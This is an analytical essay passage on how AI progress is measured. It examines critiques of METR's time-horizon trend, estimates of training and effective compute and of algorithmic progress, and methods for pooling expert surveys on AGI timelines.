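In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 makes a more radical objection, that METR's method would have produced exponential growth almost regardless of what the AIs did. The post says the trend "pops out almost tautologically" once METR assumes an S-shaped success curve. It recalculates the horizons using only each AI's overall percentage score, ignoring which tasks the AI solved, and gets much the same trend.

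The recalculation is sound. METR had done a similar calculation a few months earlier and found that horizons estimated from overall scores were always within a factor of two of its own estimates, and usually within 25%.

A steady gain in the number of tasks an AI can solve appears as a regular doubling of its time horizon because METR's task lengths are spread fairly evenly over a logarithmic scale. In a set of 100 tasks, for example, ten might take between 1 and 2 minutes, ten between 2 and 4, and so on up to about 17 hours. An AI that solves the 60 shortest has a horizon of 64 minutes. If it learns to solve the next ten, its horizon is 128 minutes. At ten more tasks a year, its horizon doubles every year.

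The S-shaped curve doesn't matter much. In a comment on the post, a METR employee replaced it with a different shape and still found exponential growth. Another commenter assumed no particular shape and estimated each AI's success rate using only tasks of similar length. The estimates were more uncertain, but the trend was similar. The post's author replied that the choice of curve now seemed less important.

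The trend is also not true by definition. AIs had to keep solving more tasks at a fairly steady rate, and they could have stalled. Longer tasks also had to be harder for them, or a single horizon would not describe their performance. That relationship holds when tasks shorter than a minute are excluded. Average success falls by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of human time without those tasks and by 7.2 with them. Excluding them reduces the share of variation in success between tasks that human time explains from 83% to about half. Some of that drop is inevitable with a narrower range of task lengths. As Kwa notes, if every task took 47 minutes, human time would explain none of the variation.

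The remaining objection is that the same results can be described in two ways. According to a comment under the post, o3 passed 66% of METR's original suite, GPT-5 passed 70% and Opus 4.5 passed 75%. The step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 is a gain of five percentage points, or roughly a doubling of the time horizon. The data give no reason to prefer either description as a measure of capability.

The post's other complaint, that there is too little data, is stronger. During 2025 the best AIs had horizons of one to four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours and none of the six that take two to four, which gave it a horizon of 59 minutes. Many of the 14 were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, and METR had published descriptions of them. An AI company could raise its score, perhaps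 unintentionally, by training on similar problems. The post offers no evidence that a company set out to do this, and says that companies have other reasons to train on such work.

### Four curves through the same points

In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) accepts that horizons have grown quickly but doubts that the data show what kind of growth it is. Moss fitted an item-response model in which ability rises over time along one of four curves. All four fit past results about equally well, but they give very different dates for future 50% horizons:

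| How ability grows | One working month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (steady doubling of the horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law (accelerating, as fitted) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The 125-year horizon matters because some forecasters use it as the point at which AI could fully automate programming.

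Moss is right that the data can't distinguish steady exponential growth from a mild acceleration or from growth that will level off later, though they do rule out a constant gain in minutes each year. METR appears to disagree on its time horizons page, which reports that exponential growth fits the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than two alternatives. But one of these adds the same number of minutes each year and the other reaches infinity at a fixed date, while Moss's curves are much closer to one another. When Kwa pointed out that Moss had left out the earliest models, Moss added them, and the four curves still fitted about equally well, although none followed a bend in the data closely. METR agrees that an S-curve looks exponential in its early stages and that small differences in the data can move its ceiling enormously.

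Moss's second claim is that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task of average difficulty. Half of all one-hour tasks are much easier than that and half are much harder, by equal amounts in log-odds. If the AI has a 99% chance on the easier tasks and a 17% chance on the harder ones, it succeeds on only 58% of one-hour tasks overall. Moss thought METR calculated its horizons for tasks of average difficulty and that horizons for randomly chosen tasks would be far shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes and Moss's was 0.8 minutes.

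Kwa and a statistician who works with METR replied that METR fits its curve to the easy and hard tasks together, so the curve already reflects most of the variation. Moss conceded that the description of METR's method was wrong. The statistician had built a similar model, and its 80% horizons for recent AIs were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's horizons were so short because the human times for many tasks are only estimates. Moss's model treats errors in those estimates as real differences in difficulty.

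A rough calculation also counts against the tenfold claim. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon is about an hour. If its 80% horizon were 0.8 minutes, task time would have to double more than six times for its success rate to fall from 80% to 50%. That implies an average slope of about 0.22, compared with an average of about 0.6 on METR's suite. METR's 80% horizons could well be wrong by a factor of two, but an error of a factor of ten is hard to reconcile with the AIs' results.

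### The same job on two clocks

The size of a doubling also depends on who does the work. In a small experiment by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to solve real problems from one of METR's code repositories. Three of the problems took maintainers five minutes each, and took contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes. A fourth took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes.

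The fourth problem was two doublings longer than the others for the maintainers, but only about half a doubling longer for the contractors. Four problems can't establish a general rule, but they show how the gap between an easy task and a hard one can depend on whose time is measured. Contractors spend much of their time learning how the project works, which takes a while even when the fix is trivial.

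Kwa and colleagues also gave the problems to three AIs: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Their success rates were roughly as expected from the contractors' times, and lower than expected from the maintainers' times. One of the five-minute problems was to write simple comments in ten files, and the AIs failed to complete it in about 30 attempts. The contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, while the AIs knew the tools but lost track of the wider project. The match with contractors' times may therefore not last as AIs get better at handling large projects.

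If the human times were all wrong by the same factor, the slope of METR's trend wouldn't change, but results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, suggest that the error can vary. That benchmark's times are estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code. Horizons based on them doubled about every 70 days, while horizons on METR's own tasks doubled every 143 days for models released in 2024. Kwa and colleagues found that the estimates were especially short compared with contractors' times on the easiest problems. This makes the weaker AIs' horizons too short and the growth too steep, which may explain part of the difference.

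The same method gives METR's contractors a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR thinks this figure is artificially low, because the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on to another task.

### Where longer isn't harder

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of METR's measure, questions whether time can measure difficulty. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. One reply is that METR has found an empirical regularity, which can be useful without a theory behind it. This defence is fair wherever the regularity holds, so it matters how far the regularity extends beyond software.

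METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. On science questions, maths contests and programming, the best AIs had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. Some of the human times were rough. For one set of maths problems, Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right.

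A doubling of task time is not the same step in capability in every field. METR also measured how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and it falls very steeply on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. Kwa estimated from his own practice for job interviews that easy puzzles take about 8 minutes and hard ones about 40 minutes, or five times as long. To match the slope on METR's own tasks, the hard puzzles would have to take about 40 times as long as the easy ones. If Kwa's estimates are right, one doubling on LiveCodeBench adds as much difficulty as about 2.3 doublings on METR's tasks. METR suspects that the hard puzzles are harder in ways other than length.

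On other benchmarks, length had little effect on success rates. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, which METR doesn't take seriously. Video length is a poor measure of human time, since a person can skip through a long video. To test whether irrelevant footage explained the weak effect of length, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video needed for the answer. Doubling the length of those parts lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, and the effect could have been zero.

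According to METR, length matters when a longer task has more steps that all have to go right. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps in a row about 60% of the time, and twenty steps about 36% of the time. But a question about a long video may need no more steps than a question about a short one. Human time can also become a weaker predictor of difficulty as AIs improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it seemed to predict difficulty well for GPT-4 Turbo but only weakly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

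A calculator is an extreme case. People take longer to multiply longer numbers, but a calculator gets every answer right until the result no longer fits on its display, so its horizon in human time depends only on the size of the display.

It is not clear how much ordinary work resembles METR's tasks in this respect. According to Nguyen and Fithian, Mertens and colleagues found in 2026 that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. When most of the AIs on a benchmark have a slope below 0.25, METR considers the link between time and success too weak for a horizon to be meaningful, and says an AI's plain percentage score may be more informative.

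## How well does training compute stand in for capability?

Unlike a time horizon, training compute doesn't depend on which tasks METR chooses or whose working time it measures. Anyone who knows the size of a model and of its training data can estimate the compute without testing the model.

### Counting the operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. FLOP/s, which many people write as FLOPS, is the number of operations a chip performs per second. Nvidia's V100 chip can perform up to 125 trillion operations a second, so at full speed it would perform about 10^19 FLOP in a day.

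A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. This gives the standard estimate:

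training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, training compute is about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count.

When a developer doesn't publish these numbers, outsiders can estimate compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the training time, the chip's top speed, and the share of that speed the chips actually reach. Chips run below top speed because they lose time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a large database of AI models, gives an example on its methods page, *Estimation*. OpenAI said that iGPT-L, a version of its 2020 model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train. Epoch assumed that the chips ran at 30% of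 top speed, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large training runs typically reach 30% to 50%, and at 50% the estimate would be two thirds higher.

That error is small by the standards of the field. Epoch is 90% confident that its best estimates are within a factor of 3 of the true value, its middling ones within a factor of 10, and its most speculative ones within a factor of 31. Its figure for GPT-4 is in the last group because it relies on second-hand reports of how long OpenAI trained the model and on what hardware. With a factor of 31 in either direction, the top of the range is almost a thousand times the bottom.

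Epoch estimates some models' training compute by comparing their benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. It warns researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute relates to scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

### Why it looked like a good unit

Secrecy aside, compute has the properties that test scores lack. It is a physical quantity with a true zero, and the operations from different stages of training can be added together. It is also convenient for forecasting, because a developer can calculate the compute for a future model from the chips it has ordered and the months it plans to run them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year, and calculates that if this continued until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000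 times more compute than today.

None of this would matter if compute had no connection with what models can do. The connection comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how well a model will do from the resources that go into it. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a text. Its loss, or prediction error, is low if it gave a high probability to the tokens that actually came next. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

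L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could avoid, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the error that comes from having a finite model and finite data. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to training runs.

Suppose that α and β are both 0.3. Making the model ten times larger then halves the second term, and using ten times as much data halves the third. Doing both takes 100 times the compute and halves the avoidable error. At that rate, each doubling of compute removes about 10% of the remaining avoidable error. As with task time, there is a question of whether equal ratios are equal gains, but for compute we at least have a formula for how much each doubling improves prediction.

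### From prediction error to useful work

The loss averages prediction error over every token, including easy ones such as the end of a common phrase. It doesn't measure whether programs work or answers are correct, which is what people care about. Performance on a task can also improve very unevenly while the loss falls steadily. If a job has ten steps that all have to go right, an AI that gets each step right 50% of the time finishes the job 0.1% of the time. At 60% per step it still finishes only 0.6% of the time, which looks like no progress. A smaller improvement, from 90% to 95% per step, raises its success rate from 35% to 60%.

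Benchmark scores rise with compute, usually along an S-shaped curve. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. With developer and release period held fixed, ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to raise a model's accuracy from 50% to about 69%.

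But compute accounted for only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45% among the major developers. Much of the remaining variation came from differences between individual models. Even after Mertens and colleagues adjusted for developer and date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

Compute looks like a better guide to the very best models. The same analysis attributes 77% of the top model's score to compute in the first period and 88% in the last, when the top model was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The 88% figure is somewhat uncertain because outsiders can only estimate how much compute GPT-4.5 used.

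In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the highest score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of compute. They fitted this upper boundary to earlier models and checked it against later ones. The boundary stayed accurate on four of six benchmarks, with an error below 2%. On mathematical reasoning it kept rising, so the same amount of compute could produce a higher score in a later year. A FLOP count is therefore a poor guide to a model's mathematical ability unless we also know when the model was developed.

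### Effective compute

Training compute alone doesn't account for better methods, so researchers try to adjust for them by using effective compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes effective compute as training compute multiplied by an efficiency gain. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the operations, a run of 10^25 FLOP that uses it counts as 3 × 10^25 FLOP with the old method.

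Training compute is an appealing measure because the growth rates behind it can be multiplied together. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year and spending on hardware by about 2.5, so compute grows almost fourfold a year. Including better algorithms, it conservatively estimates that effective compute grows tenfold a year, which implies a factor of about 2.7 for algorithms. Another published estimate puts that factor at 6, which would make the total growth more than twentyfold a year.

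So effective compute requires an exchange rate between FLOP used with new methods and FLOP used with old ones, and this rate is hard to observe. Measuring it directly would mean training a model with 2012 methods and enough compute to match a current model. Nobody does this because it would waste an enormous amount of money, so researchers have to infer the rate from models that developers built for other reasons.

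### Three, six or sixty times a year

Three estimates differ widely. They come from the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues; *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues; and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI.

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
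|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction error on standard texts, 2012–2023 | about 3 times | 1.8 to 5.3 (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | One score fitted to 38 benchmarks | about 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | An index of 10 benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16 or 57 times | 2 to 30,000 (across score levels) |

The 2024 paper modified the scaling law above so that effective model size and effective data size each grow by a constant percentage every year. Fitted to about 230 models, the modified law implied that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved roughly every eight months. This estimate covers only pre-training, when a model learns to predict text, and excludes anything developers do to the model afterwards.

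The 2025 paper measured ability more broadly. It assumed that a model's capability score C depends on its training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared large and small Llama models that Meta had trained in the same way. They then subtracted compute's contribution from progress at the frontier and attributed the remaining 0.297 points a year to better methods. With an average k of 0.168, a year of better methods raises capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

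The estimated rate of progress from better methods depends almost entirely on k, which reflects how much capability rises with compute. The first two Llama families give rates of 5× and 4× a year, while Llama 3.1, where extra compute seems to have raised capability less, gives 20×. If compute contributed less, more of the progress must have come from better methods. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

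Scher instead measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly followers become able to match a leader's results with less compute. For each score on the index, he found the least compute that any model had used to reach it so far, and tracked how quickly that minimum fell. Followers have some advantages over leaders, such as being able to train on a leader's outputs. The median decline across score levels was 16-fold per year, and an average using weights Scher chose himself was 57-fold.

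A critic commenting on the full version of the post argued that results ranging from 2 to 30,000 are a sign of an unreliable method. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, and said he expected 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The critic's forecast for one score level implied a fall of about 13 times in a year. The two disagreed more about the method than about the answer, and both thought 3 was too low for catch-up.

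Estimates of progress can depend more on the question asked than on the data. The MMLU-Pro results of Mertens and colleagues give three very different figures for roughly the same two years. Progress shared across the whole field was equivalent to multiplying training compute by 7.5 between the first period and the last, or by about 3.5 a year. The least training compute that a major developer used to reach a certain low score fell by a factor of 50. With small developers included, it fell by a factor of close to 8,000.

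Some of the lower estimates of algorithmic progress roughly agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4 times a year in 2025, and that Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3 times a year from the falling prices of open models. Epoch's newsletter estimates 10 times a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though its author says this estimate might change from day to day.

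### Savings that grow with the budget

Better data might not settle how much compute a better method saves, because the proportion may vary with scale. All three estimates assume it is the same at any scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models and removing known improvements one at a time. The 2024 estimate implied a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, but the improvements tested in the small models gave a combined gain of less than 10 times.

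Much of the missing gain seems to appear only at larger scales. The experimenters compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy level of prediction error and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At the compute developers were using in 2017, the extrapolated advantage was about 77 times. Most of the other improvements saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale.

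The exchange rate therefore depends on the size of the budget and on which old method is used for comparison. If nobody invented anything for three years but developers kept training bigger transformers, their methods would appear to get more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, because the advantage grows with scale, but would show no progress relative to the transformers of three years ago. Thermometers had a similar problem, since the same warming looked steady in mercury and accelerating in water.

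Gundlach and colleagues, however, worked with models of at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that they extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Their result is a good reason to doubt that the rate is constant, but the experiment was too small to establish a different number.

In *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*, Parker Whitfill shows that the estimates are also biased if developers with better methods tend to use more compute, or less. If they use more, researchers attribute some of the methods' effect to compute and underestimate algorithmic progress, and if they use less, researchers overestimate it. Epoch's newsletter suggests that most of the gains probably come from better training data rather than better algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs, yet a tenfold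 efficiency gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without extra chips or people. Progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations overall, ranging from none of those in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress to 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

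### How far a fixed number drifts

Suppose reaching a certain level of capability takes 10^26 FLOP of training compute today. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, the same capability will take about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in three years, 27 times less. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, the capability will take about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, 216 times less. These results differ by a factor of 8, though both rates are credible central estimates. At Scher's median of 16 times a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 4,000 over the same period.

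The catch-up rate is the relevant one here because the question is how little compute anyone needs to reach a level that someone has already reached. A forecast in FLOP therefore needs a date. So does a legal threshold, and *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that regulators would have to keep lowering it.

### The model that used less

GPT-5 is the clearest case of training compute being a poor guide to capability. OpenAI had increased training compute by about 100 times with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, released about half a year earlier.

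GPT-5 is a much better model than GPT-4.5, although it was trained with less compute. On the scale that Ho and colleagues fitted to 38 benchmarks, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found a better use for its compute. Post-training follows pre-training and includes reinforcement learning. Most language models had used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers learned to use much more reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch estimates that this let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

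In Epoch's illustration, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Tripling post-training would raise the total by 2%, while tripling pre-training would raise it by almost 200%, yet Epoch thinks that tripling post-training was at least as useful. A total in FLOP counts all operations equally, even though some add much more to capability than others.

The anomaly may be temporary. Expanding post-training took little compute at first because it started so small. By one estimate it was growing tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon make up a large part of training compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore forecast that OpenAI's next flagship would use more compute than GPT-4.5. That forecast is not an estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released a year later. For the industry, the *International AI Safety Report* says that the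 largest training runs have now likely passed 10^26 FLOP. The first model that Epoch estimated to be above that level was xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, and Epoch projected that there would be around 30 by the start of 2027.

### Whose compute counts?

A developer can also use a large model to train a smaller one. In distillation, the developer trains the smaller model to imitate the larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute used to train that model. The larger model can also generate training text, called synthetic data, for the smaller one.

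The compute total for a small distilled model usually leaves out the compute that trained its teacher, which makes the small model look extremely efficient. Including the teacher better reflects the compute needed to create the capability, but if a developer distils ten small models from one teacher, adding up their totals counts the teacher ten times. Neither rule is wrong, and the choice between them can change a model's total by a factor of 30 or more.

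Distillation also complicates the idea of effective compute. An ordinary improvement in methods lets a developer reach a given level of capability with less compute, or a higher level with the same compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach a given level, but it may not raise the highest level attainable, because at the frontier there is no better model to imitate. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their 2025 estimate for this kind of reason, while Scher's catch-up rate includes them.

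The final training run is also a small part of what a developer spends. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final run took less.

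### Compute spent on the answer

A model's performance can vary after training ends, even though its training compute is fixed. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens of working before it answers, and more working often produces better answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could run with or without this reasoning, and its training compute was the same either way. According to a comment under Scher's post, it scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index with reasoning and 41 without.

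The compute needed to answer a question is easy to estimate because answering uses only the forward step, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, that is about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A 500-token answer takes 7 × 10^13 FLOP, and one with 50,000 tokens of working takes about 100 times more. The developer could answer almost a billion questions at this longer length before using as much compute as it did on training.

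Developers can therefore train a larger model that answers directly or a smaller one that works longer on each question, a choice that training totals don't record. Which option is cheaper depends on how many questions people ask. Tadepalli therefore separates training compute from answering compute. A company that wants AI systems to do its research needs to know how much useful work each unit of answering compute yields, since that determines how many AI researchers it can run on its chips. His main source for that figure, based on a set of difficult science questions, implies that the answering compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. That is close to the 2024 estimate for pre-training, but the two rates describe different savings, and there is no reason to expect them to stay close.

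## What is being measured when expert opinions are pooled?

A pooled expert forecast measures what a group of people believe about an event that the question's author has defined.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, defining it as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said AGI already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. A few months earlier, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) had given 2050 as the date.

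The institute's definition is far more demanding. Its AGI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The two polls asked different people, and 103 is a small sample, but the definitions probably account for much of the gap between "already" and 2050, and one person could give both answers without contradiction.

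### From three answers to a curve

The longest-running series of such forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 took part. The survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), asked them about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question is about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

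Half the respondents gave the probability of high-level machine intelligence within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years it would take for that probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Each person supplied three pairs of a probability and a year, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090.

Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. They then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year to get one pooled curve, which reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

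A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave 99.98%. When he replaced the gamma curves with ones that matched every answer exactly, the pooled result barely changed.

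The way of asking matters much more. The 50% date was 17 years away among people who gave years and 34 years away among people who gave probabilities. The raw answers differ in the same way. When AI Impacts asked how long until the chance reached 50%, the median answer was 20 years, but when it asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30%. The published date of 2047 mixes the two groups, and it isn't obvious that either group's answer is the real opinion.

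### Every task or every job

AI Impacts also asked when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The pooled forecasts put the second event decades after the first:

| Survey | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation |
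|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. Some of it may come from the surrounding questions. Before giving a date for the automation of all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, then tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Also, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

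In a third method, AI Impacts asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own field had come since they joined it. Extrapolating from the 2023 answers gave a median of 19 years to go, compared with 24 years when the question was about every task and 93 when it was about every occupation.

These dates answer different questions, so anyone who quotes one as "what researchers expect" is also choosing which question to report. Adamczewski looked at 20 papers that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the later date for occupations.

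The pooled date can also move much further than the forecasts for particular tasks. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for AI doing every task moved 13 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved an average of one year earlier. Respondents may have changed their minds about the hardest tasks, which the list of 32 may not cover. ChatGPT, which came out between the two surveys, may also have changed respondents' general mood more than their detailed expectations.

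The most recent round dates from December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 responses, of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. In eight years, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18. When researchers answered the survey, no released model had a time horizon of much more than an hour. By the time AI Impacts published the results, METR had measured one at about 12 hours.

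### Ways to average

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 50%. The simplest way to pool n probabilities is their arithmetic mean:

p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Here it gives 25.5%. The main alternative converts each probability into odds, o = p/(1 − p), and takes the geometric mean:

o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and then p = o/(1 + o)

The odds are 1/99 and 1. Their product is 1/99, its square root is about 0.1, and converting back gives a probability of about 9%.

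The arithmetic mean makes sense for someone who thinks one of the two forecasters is right but can't tell which. For that person, the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, which averages to 25.5%. The drawback is that the mean barely changes when a small forecast becomes much smaller. In Adamczewski's example, forecasts of 1% and 10% have a mean of 5.5%. If the first forecaster says 0.1% instead, which is a very different opinion, the mean only drops to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds drops from 3.2% to 1.0%.

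The geometric mean also handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose both forecasters in the first example learn something that doubles their odds. They move to about 2% and 67%, and the geometric mean of the new odds gives 17%, the same as doubling the odds of the old pooled forecast. The arithmetic mean gives 34% if the forecasters update before pooling, but 41% if they pool first and then update.

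But a single forecaster who says 0% makes the geometric mean zero, however many others disagree. Many of AI Impacts' respondents answered 0% or 100%, so Adamczewski had to cap extreme answers to use the rule, and the choice of cap largely determined the result. He found that the arithmetic mean behaves roughly like the geometric mean with every answer below 10% raised to 10% and every answer above 90% lowered to 90%. He considers those caps far too severe, since the survey asks people when they would be 10% and 90% sure.

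The median is unaffected by how extreme the outlying answers are, which can be an advantage or a loss of information. When opinion is lopsided, the median can differ greatly from the mean. In the 2023 survey, the median chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5%, while the mean was 16.2%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the headlines all gave the 5% figure. Using the mean would have made the reported risk about three times as high.

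The mean of forecast dates is nearly useless because a few people give enormous numbers. On the question about every occupation, the mean time until a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, and the median was 70. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey from 2012 and 2013, let people choose any year up to 5000. Its median 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was 2040, and its mean was 2081.

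AI Impacts avoids this problem by averaging probabilities rather than years, but its method is also sensitive to people who think the event is very far off. If a quarter of respondents put the chance near zero for the next few centuries, the mean can't rise above about 75% in that time, however sure everyone else is. Adamczewski calculates that the pooled curve for every occupation doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

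Adamczewski prefers the median, partly because it gives the same answer whether one pools the years or the probabilities. With the two questions combined, the median gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement, but he is much surer that analysts should show how far people disagree. For 2048, the middle half of respondents ranged from a 1% chance to a 60% chance. The narrow band around AI Impacts' published curve shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, though it is easy to mistake for this range.

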